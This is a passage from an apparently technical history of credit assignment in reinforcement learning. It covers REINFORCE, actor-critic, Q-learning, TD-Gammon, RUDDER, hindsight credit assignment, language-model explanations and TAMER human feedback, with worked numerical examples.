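A baseline does change individual updates, and this can determine what the learner ends up doing. Suppose left always gives a reward of 1 and right a reward of 0.5. Without a baseline, whichever action the learner takes becomes more likely. The average update still favours left, but a chance run of rights can make left so rare that the learner hardly ever tries it again. With a baseline of 0.75, every update makes left more likely, because left's reward is above the baseline and right's is below it.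 Williams reported that adaptive baselines could greatly speed up learning, though his theory gave no reason to prefer one baseline over another.

REINFORCE can also use backpropagation to assign credit inside a network. If every unit behaves at random, learning can rely on how each unit's variations correlate with the reward, but this ignores the known connections between units. Williams showed that a network can instead confine randomness to its output units. Backpropagation then calculates how each weight affected the probability of the chosen output, and the reward minus the baseline sets the size and sign of the weight's change.

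### Updates on the two-choice task

In the two-choice task, the reward depends only on the first choice, with left earning 1 and right earning 0. If both choices are made at even odds, the average reward is 0.5, which serves as the baseline. After a run that goes left, then right, and earns 1, REINFORCE multiplies the update for both choices by $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. With a correct value function, the multiplier would instead be each choice's own advantage, which is 0.5 for the first and 0 for the second.

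| Run | Reward | REINFORCE: first choice | REINFORCE: second choice | Correct values: first choice | Correct values: second choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Left, right | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Right, left | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Right, right | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

To turn these numbers into weight changes, we can give each choice one weight $w$ and set the probability of left to $p = 1/(1 + e^{-w})$. The gradient of the log-probability is then $1 - p$ after a left and $-p$ after a right, or 0.5 and −0.5 when left and right are equally likely. REINFORCE changes the first weight by $+0.25\alpha$ in all four runs, because strengthening a rewarded left and weakening an unrewarded right both make left more likely. It changes the second weight by $+0.25\alpha$ in two runs and $-0.25\alpha$ in the other two, so the average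 change is zero.

REINFORCE therefore learns which choice matters without calculating it, but only over many runs. If the policy stayed at even odds for 100 runs with $\alpha = 0.01$, the first weight would rise by 0.25, while the second would typically end up about 0.025 from its starting value.

The noise is worse when many choices share a weight, as they do in a neural network. Suppose one relevant choice and $n$ irrelevant ones depend on the same weight. Each run adds a useful change of $0.25\alpha$ and random changes that typically total $0.25\alpha\sqrt{n}$. To reduce the noise to a tenth of the useful change, the learner must average over $100n$ runs, which means 100 runs with one irrelevant choice and 9,900 with 99. Correct values would remove this noise completely, but the learner would have to learn them first.

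Williams found that REINFORCE was generally very slow even when it succeeded, especially when a single reward came at the end of many steps. He also found that it often needed a carefully chosen reward function, because with the more obvious ones it converged to poor solutions. It is still used because it is simple, and GRPO, a method for training language models, is derived from it.

### The actor and the critic

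A learned value function can provide the more precise credit in the table. In *Neuronlike Adaptive Elements That Can Solve Difficult Learning Control Problems*, Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983) built a system with two parts, now called an *actor* and a *critic*. The actor chose actions, and the critic learned to predict future reward by TD learning. The critic's prediction errors trained both parts.

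The task was to balance a pole hinged to a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The only feedback was a failure signal when the pole fell or the cart reached the end of its track. In *Training and Tracking in Robotics*, Selfridge, Sutton and Barto describe how the same learning system divided the possible positions and speeds of the cart and pole into 162 regions and had to learn which way to push in each.

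At each step, the critic calculates the TD error $\delta_t$, and each region's weight in the actor changes by $\alpha\,\delta_t\,e_t$, where the eligibility trace $e_t$ records which way the actor recently pushed in that region. Suppose a failure counts as −1, $\gamma$ is 0.95, and the critic predicts −0.8 when the pole leans far over and −0.3 when it is nearly upright. A push that brings the pole back from the first region to the second produces an error of $0.95 \times (-0.3) + 0.8 = 0.515$, so the actor becomes more likely to repeat it. If the pole falls from the first region instead, the error is only $-1 + 0.8 = -0.2$, because the critic's prediction was already close to −1. An actor trained directly on the failure signal never gets positive feedback, even for an excellent recovery.

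Within 100 attempts, the 1983 system balanced the pole for more than 60,000 steps, or about twenty minutes at fifty steps a second. Rosen, Goodwin and Vidal, in *Learning by State Recurrence Detection*, repeated the experiment ten times with the critic and ten times without it. After 100 attempts, the actor lasted an average of 1,578 steps (about half a minute) on its own and 131,297 steps (about 44 minutes) with the critic.

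Rosen and colleagues also tried to get an informative signal without a critic. They rewarded the actor whenever it returned to a region it had already visited, with a larger reward for a quicker return. This version lasted about 400,000 steps. The method suits balancing, where returning to an earlier state means that nothing has fallen over, but in chess it would reward moving a piece back and forth. Unlike a critic, it depends on knowing beforehand that returning to earlier states is good for the task.

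Pole balancing also provided a test of Minsky's advice to start with easier problems. Selfridge and colleagues found that a system trained only on a 2-metre track failed more than 250 times on average before it could balance the pole for 10,000 steps. When they trained it on tracks of 4.8, 4, 3 and finally 2 metres, it failed 82 times across all four tracks.

They also added a small penalty for keeping the pole within one degree of vertical, and the system learned, without being shown how, to cut its time there from 22% to 8%. Larger penalties made it fail more often, because the penalty for hitting the end of the track was then smaller by comparison.

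These were all simulations. In *Pole Balancing on a Real Rig Using a Reinforcement Learning Controller*, Jervis and Fallside (1992) had the 1983 controller learn on a physical pendulum in real time, and its performance improved there too.

### Learning the value of each action

Chris Watkins found another way to connect prediction with choice in his 1989 doctoral thesis. His method, *Q-learning*, predicts the return from each action in each state and needs no separate actor. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and reaching state $s'$, the learner makes the update

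$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Big)$$

To act well, it chooses the action with the highest $Q$, and it sometimes tries others to keep learning.

If every value in the two-choice task starts at 0, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 1$, a first run of left, right, reward 1 raises the value of the second choice to 0.5. The value of the first choice stays at 0, because the values in the next state were still 0 when the learner reached it. Repeating the run moves the value of the first choice halfway towards 0.5, to 0.25. With enough varied experience, the value of going left first approaches 1 and that of going right first stays at 0. The values of both second choices after a left also approach 1, so the learner has no reason to prefer either.

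The maximum in the formula lets Q-learning learn about the best policy while following a different one. A later mistake doesn't count against a good first move, because the update assumes the best action is taken from the next state onwards. The learner can therefore explore freely or learn from records of someone else's behaviour. Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) presented the method as a simple, direct way to control a system whose transition probabilities are unknown, without first building a model of it.

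Watkins and Peter Dayan published a full proof in 1992 that Q-learning converges to the correct values under certain conditions. There must be finitely many states and actions, each pair must have its own entry in a table, and the next state and reward must depend only on the current state and action. Rewards must be bounded and $\gamma$ must be less than 1. The learner must try every action in every state infinitely often. Finally, the learning rates used for each pair must satisfy

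$$\sum_n \alpha_n = \infty, \qquad \sum_n \alpha_n^2 < \infty$$

The first condition lets the learner overcome an initial error of any size. The second makes the steps shrink fast enough for chance variation to average out. A rate of $1/n$ on the $n$th visit meets both.

Taking the maximum also tends to overestimate values while the estimates are still uncertain. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The larger estimate is 1 in three cases out of four and −1 in the other, so it averages 0.5. Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz pointed out in 1993 that bootstrapping passes such overestimates back to earlier states.

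### TD-Gammon

Backgammon has something like $10^{20}$ positions, too many for a table, so Gerald Tesauro of IBM used a neural network. His program, TD-Gammon, took a description of the board as input, passed it through a single layer of 40 or 80 hidden units, and estimated the probability of each way the game could end. To choose a move, it scored the position that each legal move would produce and picked the move with the best score. It had no separate policy to train, because the rules of backgammon determine those positions.

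TD-Gammon started with random weights and learned by playing against itself. TD($\lambda$) adjusted the network after every move, and backpropagation calculated each weight's share of the change. The earliest games often lasted hundreds or thousands of moves because the network had not yet learned how to finish a game.

Tesauro's earlier program, Neurogammon, had learned from moves chosen by human experts and used features of the board that he had designed by hand. After 300,000 games of self-play, an early TD-Gammon that used only the raw board played about as well. Later versions added the hand-designed features, and from version 2.0 the program also considered the opponent's possible replies. Tesauro reported in 1995 how these versions did against some of the world's best players:

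| Version | Hidden units | Training games | Games against experts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 80 | 300,000 | 51 | Lost by 13 points |
| 2.0 | 40 | 800,000 | 38 | Lost by 7 points |
| 2.1 | 80 | 1,500,000 | 40 | Lost by 1 point |

Forty games are too few to show exactly how close version 2.1 was in skill to its opponent, the former world champion Bill Robertie. Even if every game had been worth one point, chance alone would typically have moved the total by about six points. But experts studied the program's moves and changed how they played some opening rolls, which is good evidence that it had learned something they did not know.

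It is less clear how much of this success was due to TD learning. Dice lead even a player with fixed habits into new positions, so a backgammon program explores without having to vary its own play. Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair trained a backgammon network by a much cruder method. They made random changes to its weights and shifted the weights towards those of any changed version that beat the original. The network played respectably, though less well than TD-Gammon, and they argued that much of the success came from self-play at backgammon.

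With a perfect simulator, a program can also estimate the value of a move without bootstrapping. In *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, Tesauro and Galperin (1996) use a fixed policy to simulate many games from the same position and candidate move, then average the results. The program can then return to the original position and try another move, which a learner in the real world usually cannot do.

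### When bootstrapping diverges

The proofs for Q-learning assume a table, where changing one value doesn't affect the others. In a network, states share weights, so correcting one prediction changes others. If a correction raises the later prediction more than the earlier one it was meant to correct, the error grows.

Two states are enough to show this. State 1 leads to state 2, and state 2 leads back to itself. There are no rewards, so both values should be 0. The learner has one weight and predicts $V(1) = w$ and $V(2) = 2w$, so $w = 0$ gives the correct values. Let $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, and start with $w = 1$. The TD error for moving from state 1 to state 2 is $0.9 \times 2 - 1 = 0.8$, so $w$ rises to 1.08. This also raises the prediction for state 2, which was already too high.

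An update from state 2 to itself has an error of $-0.2w$. Since $V(2)$ changes twice as fast as $w$, this update instead lowers $w$ by $0.1 \times 2 \times 0.2w = 0.04w$. If the learner alternates between the two updates, $w$ grows by about 3.7% per round and reaches about 37 after 100 rounds. If it updates state 2 three times for every update of state 1, $w$ shrinks towards 0.

Leemon Baird published a larger example in 1995, in which several outer states lead to a central state that leads back to itself. Again there are no rewards, and the learner has enough weights to represent the correct values exactly. When it updates every state equally often, the weights grow without limit. This is the kind of feedback loop Minsky had feared in 1961, with predictions based on one another instead of on rewards.

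In both examples, a learner that followed the transitions would spend most of its time in the state that leads back to itself, and correct that state's value often enough to prevent the growth. Values can grow this way when states are updated in different proportions from those the policy would produce. Q-learning can learn from behaviour other than the policy it is learning about, so it runs this risk once a network replaces the table. TD-Gammon learned from games it had played itself, which probably helped, although no convergence proof covered its network and changing policy.

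Baird proposed changing both the earlier and the later prediction to reduce the squared error between them, instead of moving only the earlier one towards the later. This method converges in his example but often learns more slowly. When the next state is partly random, an unbiased version also needs two independent samples of what follows the same action, which are hard to get without a simulator.

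### Comparing the three approaches

| | Prediction errors alone | Reward alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Q-learning, TD-Gammon | MENACE, REINFORCE | Actor-critic |
| Signal needed | Rewards and the states that follow | The return of each run and a record of its actions | Rewards, the states that follow and a record of actions |
| What it learns | Values, from which it derives its actions | A policy | A policy and its values |
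| When it can learn | After every step | At the end of a run | After every step |
| Main ways it fails | Wrong values spread to earlier states, and can diverge in a network | Noise makes it slow, and it can settle on a poor policy | A wrong critic trains the actor to do the wrong thing |

Knowing the value of each action does not always lead directly to a good policy. In rock-paper-scissors, the best policy against a skilled opponent is to play each option at random, a third of the time. All three options then have the same value, so picking the highest value gives no basis for mixing them in those proportions. REINFORCE adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, so it can represent such a policy. It also works when there are too many possible actions to compare, such as exact steering angles.

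The actor-critic keeps this flexibility and usually needs fewer runs, but it depends on the critic being roughly accurate. Suppose an untrained critic predicts 0.5 everywhere in the two-choice task, and the learner chooses left, then right, and receives a reward of 1. The first choice produces an error of 0 and the second an error of 0.5, so without an eligibility trace all the credit goes to the second choice, which didn't matter. The credit shifts to the first choice as the critic learns that the state after a left is worth 1. The policy the critic evaluates also keeps changing, so in *Actor-Critic Algorithms* Konda and Tsitsiklis have the critic learn on a faster time scale than the actor, which lets it keep up.

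If the learner cannot tell after its first choice whether it went left or right, one-step errors never credit that choice, however long it trains. REINFORCE with a baseline of 0.5 still gives that choice +0.5 after a left and −0.5 after a right. It learns to go left, but it has to average out the same noise from the second choice as before.

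## Long delays and hidden states, 1994 to 2026

The proof that Q-learning converges assumes that the current state contains everything that affects what happens next. When the learner sees less than that, researchers model the task as a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP).

A POMDP has states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities like any other decision process, but the learner never receives the state $s_t$. It receives an observation $o_t$, which occurs with probability $O(o_t \mid s_t)$. All it has to go on is its history:

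$$h_t = (o_0, a_0, r_0, o_1, a_1, r_1, \ldots, o_t)$$

The best policy may therefore have to depend on the whole history. Such a policy can become very large, because even with two actions and two observations, the number of possible histories can quadruple at every step. A *memoryless* policy is much smaller, since it looks only at the current observation.

### Two rooms that look the same

*Perceptual aliasing* occurs when different states produce the same observation. Suppose rooms A and B look identical, and each has a left and a right door. In A, the left door gives a reward of 1 and leads to B. In B, the right door gives a reward of 1 and leads to A. The other two doors give no reward and lead back into the same room.

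A memoryless learner that always goes left earns at most one reward, because it then stays in B forever. One that always goes right gets stuck in A in the same way. A learner that tosses a coin picks the rewarded door half the time, so it earns 0.5 per step on average. With a discount of 0.9, its expected return is $0.5/(1 - 0.9) = 5$, compared with at most 1 for either fixed rule, and the gap grows without limit as the discount approaches 1. Randomness helps here because it gets the learner out of the room where a fixed rule would keep failing, whereas in rock-paper-scissors it protects a player from an opponent.

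Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, therefore included random policies in the search. They also showed that even the best memoryless policy can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy for a learner that sees the state. In the two rooms, a learner that remembered only which door it took last could alternate between left and right and miss at most one reward.

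Q-learning does badly here. While the learner chooses doors by coin toss, the value of each door approaches 5, which is what choosing at random earns. Once the learner starts picking the door with the higher value, it gets stuck. That door's value falls until it is lower than the other's, and the learner switches, earns one reward and gets stuck again. The value of an observation is an average over the states that produce it, weighted by how often the policy visits each one. Changing the policy changes those weights, so the values that justified the change are no longer correct.

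Hidden states cause fewer problems when learning relies less on bootstrapping. In 1998 John Loch and Satinder Singh tested Sarsa($\lambda$), which resembles Q-learning but bootstraps from the action the learner actually takes next and adds an eligibility trace. It efficiently found the best fixed memoryless policy for several POMDPs from the literature, and the results suggested that it needed the trace to do so. As in the two-choice task, the trace carries credit back past observations that look alike. In *The Effect of Eligibility Traces on Finding Optimal Memoryless Policies*, Loch (1998) then cut the trace off after a fixed number of steps and found that this version could still succeed.

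These methods have limits. *Learning Policies with External Memory* cites Michael Littman's proof that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every problem. A trace also cannot make a learner do well in the two rooms, where every fixed rule is bad.

### Finding a reward and crediting it

In 2015 a team at DeepMind published DQN, a program that combined Q-learning with a deep neural network and learned to play Atari video games from screen pixels. It reached more than 75% of a professional human tester's score on 29 of 49 games. A single frame does not show which way a ball is moving, so the program received the last four frames together, which is enough memory for a game like Pong. To keep Q-learning stable, it trained on randomly chosen past moves and bootstrapped from an older copy of its network.

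DQN scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to climb down ladders, jump to a rope and get past a rolling skull to reach a key, and earns nothing until then. DQN explored by sometimes pressing buttons at random, which almost never leads to the key. It had no reward to assign credit for, so a better way of assigning credit would not have helped. Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) confirmed this in *Optimizing agent behavior over long time scales by transporting value*, where the special mechanism in their method for long delays never switched on in this game.

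Their own tasks pose the opposite problem, in which the learner finds rewards by chance but cannot tell what earned them. In Active Visual Match, the learner starts in a two-room maze with a coloured square on one of its walls. It then spends 30 seconds in another room collecting apples, which earn points. Finally, it sees four coloured squares and gets 10 points for going to the one that matches the square in the maze. Choosing among the four at random earns 3.25 points on average. The learner should therefore look for the square at the start, although this earns nothing for more than half a minute.

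No choice of discount works well here. The learner acts 15 times a second, so the apple phase lasts 450 steps. With $\gamma = 0.96$, a reward 450 steps away counts for about a hundred-millionth of its value. With $\gamma = 0.998$ it keeps about 40%, but the learner then also credits the apples to its search of the maze. The points from apples had a variance of 630, or a standard deviation of about 25, so their variation obscures the 6.75 points that finding the square can add. Hung and colleagues calculated that when this variance is large, the signal-to-noise ratio is inversely proportional to it. None of the standard learners they tried learned to look for the square.

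### RUDDER

TD learning reduces this noise, but it passes the reward back one step at a time. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove that the number of updates TD learning needs can grow exponentially with the delay. The effect of the delay depends on the learning rate. Suppose a chain of states ends in a reward of 1, every value starts at 0, and we count the runs until TD(0) raises a state's value to 0.5. With a rate of $1/n$ on the $n$th run, which meets the conditions for convergence, a state ten steps from the reward needs several thousand runs and a state twenty steps away needs more than 100 million. With a constant rate of 0.1, the same two states need about 100 and 200 runs.

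RUDDER avoids the chain by turning the problem into supervised learning. It trains a network on complete runs to predict the return, using the return that each run actually earned as the correct answer. The network is an LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads a run one step at a time and carries information forward in memory cells. It makes a new prediction after every step, and RUDDER pays each step the change in that prediction. Suppose a run earns 1 for opening a door at the end:

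| Step | Predicted return after it | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Looks around | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Picks up a key | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Eats an apple | 0.8 | 0 |
| Takes a wrong turning | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Reaches and opens the door | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Correction to the actual return | 1 | 0.1 |

The new rewards add up to 1, the run's original total. Every run keeps its total in this way, so the policies that were best under the original reward are still best. But the learner now gets most of the reward when it picks up the key, and an ordinary RL method can learn from that immediately.

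These payments look like TD errors, and they add up for the same reason that Sutton's daily forecast changes did. The difference is in how the predictions are learned. In TD(0), the prediction after picking up the key improves only once the prediction after eating the apple has improved. The LSTM learns both directly from the return. If its predictions were perfect, the average payment for a step would be

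$$\mathbb{E}[\text{payment}_t] = Q^\pi(s_t, a_t) - Q^\pi(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

and no action would have any effect on the payments expected after it. To compare actions in a state, the learner would only need to average their immediate payments.

A return predictor can still miss the decisive step. If the key stays on screen for the rest of the run after the player picks it up, a network can predict the return from a later screen without using the moment of pickup. Arjona-Medina and colleagues reduced this problem by feeding the network the differences between successive states, in which the key appears only once. They chose an LSTM partly because its predictions tend to stay the same until it stores something new. An ordinary network predicts the return afresh from every state, so its errors fluctuate, and RUDDER would add each fluctuation to the learner's reward.

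They tested RUDDER on small tasks with misleading early rewards. In one, a learner on a 31-by-31 grid could defuse a bomb, which half the time brought a reward of 1,000 at the end of the run. Each step towards the bomb brought a small penalty, and each step away brought a small reward. In another, only the first two of 20 moves mattered. The right pair brought an immediate penalty of 50 and a reward of 150 at the end, while any other pair brought an immediate reward of 50. Over 100 trials at each delay, RUDDER learned significantly faster than every method they compared it with, including TD($\lambda$), and its lead grew with the delay.

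The results on Atari games were weaker. Arjona-Medina and colleagues added RUDDER to PPO (proximal policy optimization), an actor-critic method that limits how far the policy moves in each update. RUDDER learned faster than PPO alone on 32 of 52 games. It finished with a higher score on 29 and a lower one on 23, a difference that could easily be chance. It did considerably better on Bowling, Solaris, Venture and Seaquest, which the researchers had chosen for their delayed rewards, but they did only three training runs per game. They warn that training the LSTM wastes time when rewards are not delayed, and that the LSTM has trouble with very long episodes. On Atari they had to cut the episodes into chunks of 500 frames.

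Later methods simplified the idea. According to *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023), one approach trains a network to give each step a reward so that the rewards add up to the return. Another, called IRCR, divides the return equally among the steps. An equal split doesn't show which steps mattered in a single run, but over many runs, a step that occurs mostly in runs with high returns gets a higher average share.

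### Hindsight credit assignment

RUDDER looks for the step at which the forecast changed. Hindsight credit assignment, the method Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed in 2019, starts from the outcome and asks how likely each action looks now that the outcome is known. The version that divides up the total return appeared earlier, in the comparison of credit measures. Their other version treats each later state as a separate outcome. Let $h_k(a \mid s, S_k)$ be the probability that the learner took action $a$ in state $s$, given that it was in state $S_k$ after $k$ more steps. Then

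$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k \ge 1} \gamma^k\, \frac{h_k(a \mid s, S_k)}{\pi(a \mid s)}\, R_k\right]$$

where $R_k$ is the reward received in $S_k$. If the action made no difference to reaching that state, the ratio is 1. It is above 1 if the action made the state more likely, and below 1 if it made the state less likely. To get the advantage, the method subtracts 1 from the ratio, so rewards that the action did not affect drop out. In Active Visual Match, accurate ratios would remove the apples from the credit for searching the maze.

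Suppose a policy takes a shortcut 10% of the time and a long path 90% of the time. The shortcut always reaches a goal worth 1, and the long path reaches it half the time, so 55% of runs succeed. Of the successful runs, $0.1/0.55$, or about 18%, took the shortcut. Dividing this share by the policy's 10% gives a ratio of about 1.82 for the shortcut, and the same calculation gives 0.91 for the long path. Averaging over all runs gives $0.55 \times 1.82 = 1$ for the shortcut and $0.55 \times 0.91 = 0.5$ for the long path, the correct values.

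Every successful run counts in both averages, whichever path it took. A learner can therefore raise its estimate for the shortcut after a run on the long path, which ordinary methods cannot do. It still needs some experience of the shortcut, because it learns $h$ from its own runs. It does this by supervised learning, training a network to predict the action from two states. Harutyunyan and colleagues expected this to be easier than learning a full model of the environment, because there are usually far fewer actions than states.

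They tried both versions on three very small tasks, with 100 runs of each:

- In a five-step chain with a shortcut at every step, conditioning on states shifted the policy towards the shortcut faster than an actor-critic did.
- In a chain where only the first choice mattered and the states in between looked alike, conditioning on states coped best with random rewards along the way. Conditioning on the return did no better than the standard method, because it had to model the noise too.
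- In a single choice between two actions with overlapping rewards, averaging 1 and 2, both versions beat the standard method. When the resulting state was hidden, only conditioning on the return still did.

Neither version works everywhere, and the tasks were too small to show whether a large network could learn $h$ well enough. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists learning $h$ from limited data as an open question. Small errors in $h$ can greatly change the return-based version's updates, because it multiplies the return by $1 - \pi/h$. If $\pi$ is 0.5 and the true $h$ is 0.1, the multiplier should be −4, but if the network estimates $h$ as 0.01, it becomes −49.

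### Temporal value transport

Hung and colleagues used the agent's memory to decide where credit should go. At each step, the agent compresses what it sees into a list of numbers and stores the list. It also searches its stored lists for ones that help it predict the return or choose an action. For example, it learns to respond to the four coloured squares by looking up the list it stored when it saw a square in the maze.

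Temporal value transport uses this lookup as a link between the two moments. If the agent retrieves a memory strongly enough at time $t'$, the method adds some of the value predicted at $t'$ to the reward at the earlier time $t$:

$$r_t \leftarrow r_t + \alpha\, w_{t'}(t)\, \hat V_{t'}$$

Here $w_{t'}(t)$ is the share of attention that the lookup gave to time $t$, and $\alpha$ slightly reduces the extra reward. If the agent predicts 8 points when it reaches the squares, gives half its attention to the moment in the maze, and $\alpha$ is 0.9, that moment gets an extra reward of 3.6, while the time spent on the apples in between gets none. The method skips lookups of very recent moments, which ordinary discounting already handles.

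With this addition, the agent learned to search the maze for the square. Without it, the same agent scored about 4.5 in the last phase, slightly above chance, because it sometimes saw the square by accident. In another task, the agent had to pick up a key, collect apples for a while, and then open a door. It looked up its memory of the key to predict whether the door would open, even though it didn't need that memory to walk to the door, and this lookup was enough to send credit back. In the first phase of that task, the variance of the learning target was nearly a hundred times lower than that of the full return. A simpler agent with an LSTM and no discounting could also learn to fetch the key, but only when the number of apples varied little.

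An agent may retrieve a memory because it predicts the reward, even if the remembered event did not cause the reward. The agent would then credit whatever it was doing at the time. The extra rewards also change the total reward for the run, so unlike RUDDER, the method does not guarantee that the best policy stays the best. Hung and colleagues call it a heuristic and found that it did slightly worse on one task without a long delay.

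### Remembering is not crediting

Both RUDDER and value transport depend on memory, so a network with a better memory might solve the problem without them. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* using transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. A transformer can directly access any earlier step within a fixed window.

They first separated a task's *memory length* from its *credit assignment length*. Memory length is how far back a learner must look to predict the next reward and observation. Credit assignment length is how many steps of reward one must add up before the best action's total starts to exceed the others'. If the only reward comes at the end of a run of $T$ steps, the credit assignment length is $T$. Many earlier tests of memory or credit assignment had required both.

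Their T-maze is a long corridor that ends in a junction, with the goal on one side. A sign at the other end of the corridor shows which side the goal is on. In the passive version, the learner starts at the sign and gets a small penalty whenever it falls behind schedule on its way to the junction. It needs a long memory, but every wrong step is penalized immediately, so the credit assignment length is 1. In the active version, the sign is one step to the left of the start. Stepping left carries no penalty but earns nothing until the end, when knowing the goal's side raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 1.

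In the passive maze, transformers succeeded with memory lengths of up to 1,500 steps, while LSTMs began to fail at 250. In the active maze, both failed at 250 steps. The transformers failed there because they had not learned that the first step mattered. They had remembered the sign for six times as long in the passive maze, and they regularly reached the junction.

Transformers did help with moderate delays of around 100 steps. Two layers worked better than one, but four did no better than two. Ni and colleagues used small networks and trained them with standard RL algorithms that bootstrap, so larger models or other training methods might do better. Their results show that a network can store the decisive observation and still get no useful signal about the action that led to it.

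### Explanations from a language model

The methods described so far have to learn from experience which events are connected. A person who sees someone open a door with a key does not need hundreds of examples to guess that picking up the key mattered. In *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (October 2026), Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee take this kind of background knowledge from a language model, using a method they call Explanatory World Models.

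After a run, the language model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) reads the record and lists the earlier events that explain each outcome, giving each event a weight between 0 and 1. The method then divides the reward among those events in proportion to their weights. It can repeat this step, passing each event's share back to the events that explain it, without calling the language model again or changing the total reward.

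One example comes from Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools. Collecting wood was worth 0.5 points, making a wooden sword 1.5 and collecting stone 2, but the learner received all 4 points together at the end of the run. The first round of explanation moved the points back to these three achievements. The second moved some of them further back, to steps such as placing a table and making a pickaxe, which had earned no points. Collecting wood received the most, about 1.6 to 1.8 points, because several later steps depended on it.

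When Corcoll and colleagues moved the rewards for Crafter's technology achievements to the end of the run, PPO with a recurrent network performed close to random play. Their method beat PPO in all eight combinations of discount and maximum run length. LaRe, which uses a language model to design the features from which a network learns to predict the return, scored close to their method when runs were limited to 150 steps, but about half as much when the limit was 1,000.

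In WordCraft, a game in which players combine items to make new ones, all the methods solved two-step recipes. On three-step recipes, PPO did little better than chance and LaRe barely learned. The new method almost matched a version that was given the true recipes.

These tests favour a language model, because WordCraft is based on a popular game whose recipes mostly follow common sense, and Crafter's tools work much as they do in other games. With arbitrary recipes, it would lose this advantage. The language model also never checks an explanation by replaying the run without the event. If it holds a plausible but false belief about what causes success, it will credit the wrong action run after run, and more data will not average the error out.

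### Plain PPO on Craftax

In September 2026, a much simpler approach did well on Craftax, a harder game that extends Crafter with dungeons, spells and a final boss. Craftax has 67 achievements, and a run can last 100,000 steps. *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax* (Cornelisse, 2026) reports training a network of 14 million weights from scratch, using PPO with an LSTM and none of the special methods described above. After 20 billion steps, the network scored 162, or 71% of the maximum, and reached the sixth dungeon level.

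Success in Craftax does not show that enough computing power makes special credit methods unnecessary, because the game gives a reward the first time a player unlocks each achievement in a run. Corcoll and colleagues had held the rewards back until the end. The achievements act as the subgoals that Minsky recommended in 1961. Long before it meets the boss, the learner gets a signal that it has done something useful, which is the information that RUDDER and the language model's explanations are meant to recover.

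Easy early rewards, which Montezuma's Revenge lacks, also help with exploration. Cornelisse ran an untrained network for 1,000 episodes of up to 10,000 steps, and it unlocked only 14 of the 67 achievements. It placed a stone in about 1% of episodes and entered the dungeon in 0.4%. The other 53 achievements came within reach only as the policy learned from the easier ones.

Craftax still requires some credit assignment over long delays. Gathering materials for armour, for instance, exposes the player to monsters immediately but helps much later in the dungeon. The result is therefore good evidence that an ordinary actor-critic with a memory can handle long tasks when there are rewards along the way and experience is easy to generate. A simulator made those 20 billion steps practical, since they would take about 42 years at 15 steps a second.

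The case for special methods is stronger where nobody can list the achievements in advance, or where each run takes a lot of time and money. The two Crafter-based experiments don't show how much stronger, because they differ in both the game and the placement of the rewards. Training Cornelisse's network for the same 20 billion steps, with all the rewards moved to the end of each episode, would show how much of its success came from rewarding achievements as they happened.

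## Turning human judgements into reward, 2008 to 2022

Craftax rewards its player automatically for each new achievement, but a program that recognises a graceful backflip or a helpful answer is much harder to write. Researchers therefore began to train learners on people's judgements. A person who judges each action soon after it happens also does part of the credit assignment, because the learner no longer has to wait for the final result.

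### Button presses and reaction times

In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) had people train a program to play Tetris by signalling approval or disapproval of its moves. The program learned to predict this feedback from a weighted sum of features of the board, correcting the weights after each signal with a rule much like Widrow and Hoff's. It then played the move with the highest predicted approval. It learned nothing from moves that got no feedback, because the trainer might have been satisfied or not paying attention.

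TAMER chooses the move it predicts the trainer will approve of most, without counting the approval that later moves might earn. Knox and Stone reasoned that a trainer who approves of a move has already considered its long-term effects. Because the trainer accounts for the long delays, the program only has to learn to predict approval, which is an ordinary supervised learning problem.

By its third game of Tetris, the TAMER program cleared about 66 lines on average, while one earlier learning program had needed 120 games to reach 50. Methods that searched directly for good policies cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. Most of TAMER's trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve its play further.

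Tetris is slow enough for a person to judge each move separately. In Mountain Car, a simulated car has to rock back and forth in a valley until it has enough speed to climb out, and it chooses a new action about every 150 milliseconds. By the time the trainer presses a key, the car has already done something else. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, dealt with this by treating the trainer's reaction time as a probability distribution with density $f(x)$. An action that began $t_i$ seconds before the press and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it gets the credit

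$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx$$

which is the probability that the trainer was reacting to that action. The credits for all recent actions add up to 1. For Mountain Car, they treated all reaction times between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely and all others as impossible. If a press comes just as an action ends, the last four actions get these credits:

| When the action happened | Credit |
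|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 seconds before the press | 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 seconds | 0.25 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 seconds | 0.375 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 seconds | 0.375 |

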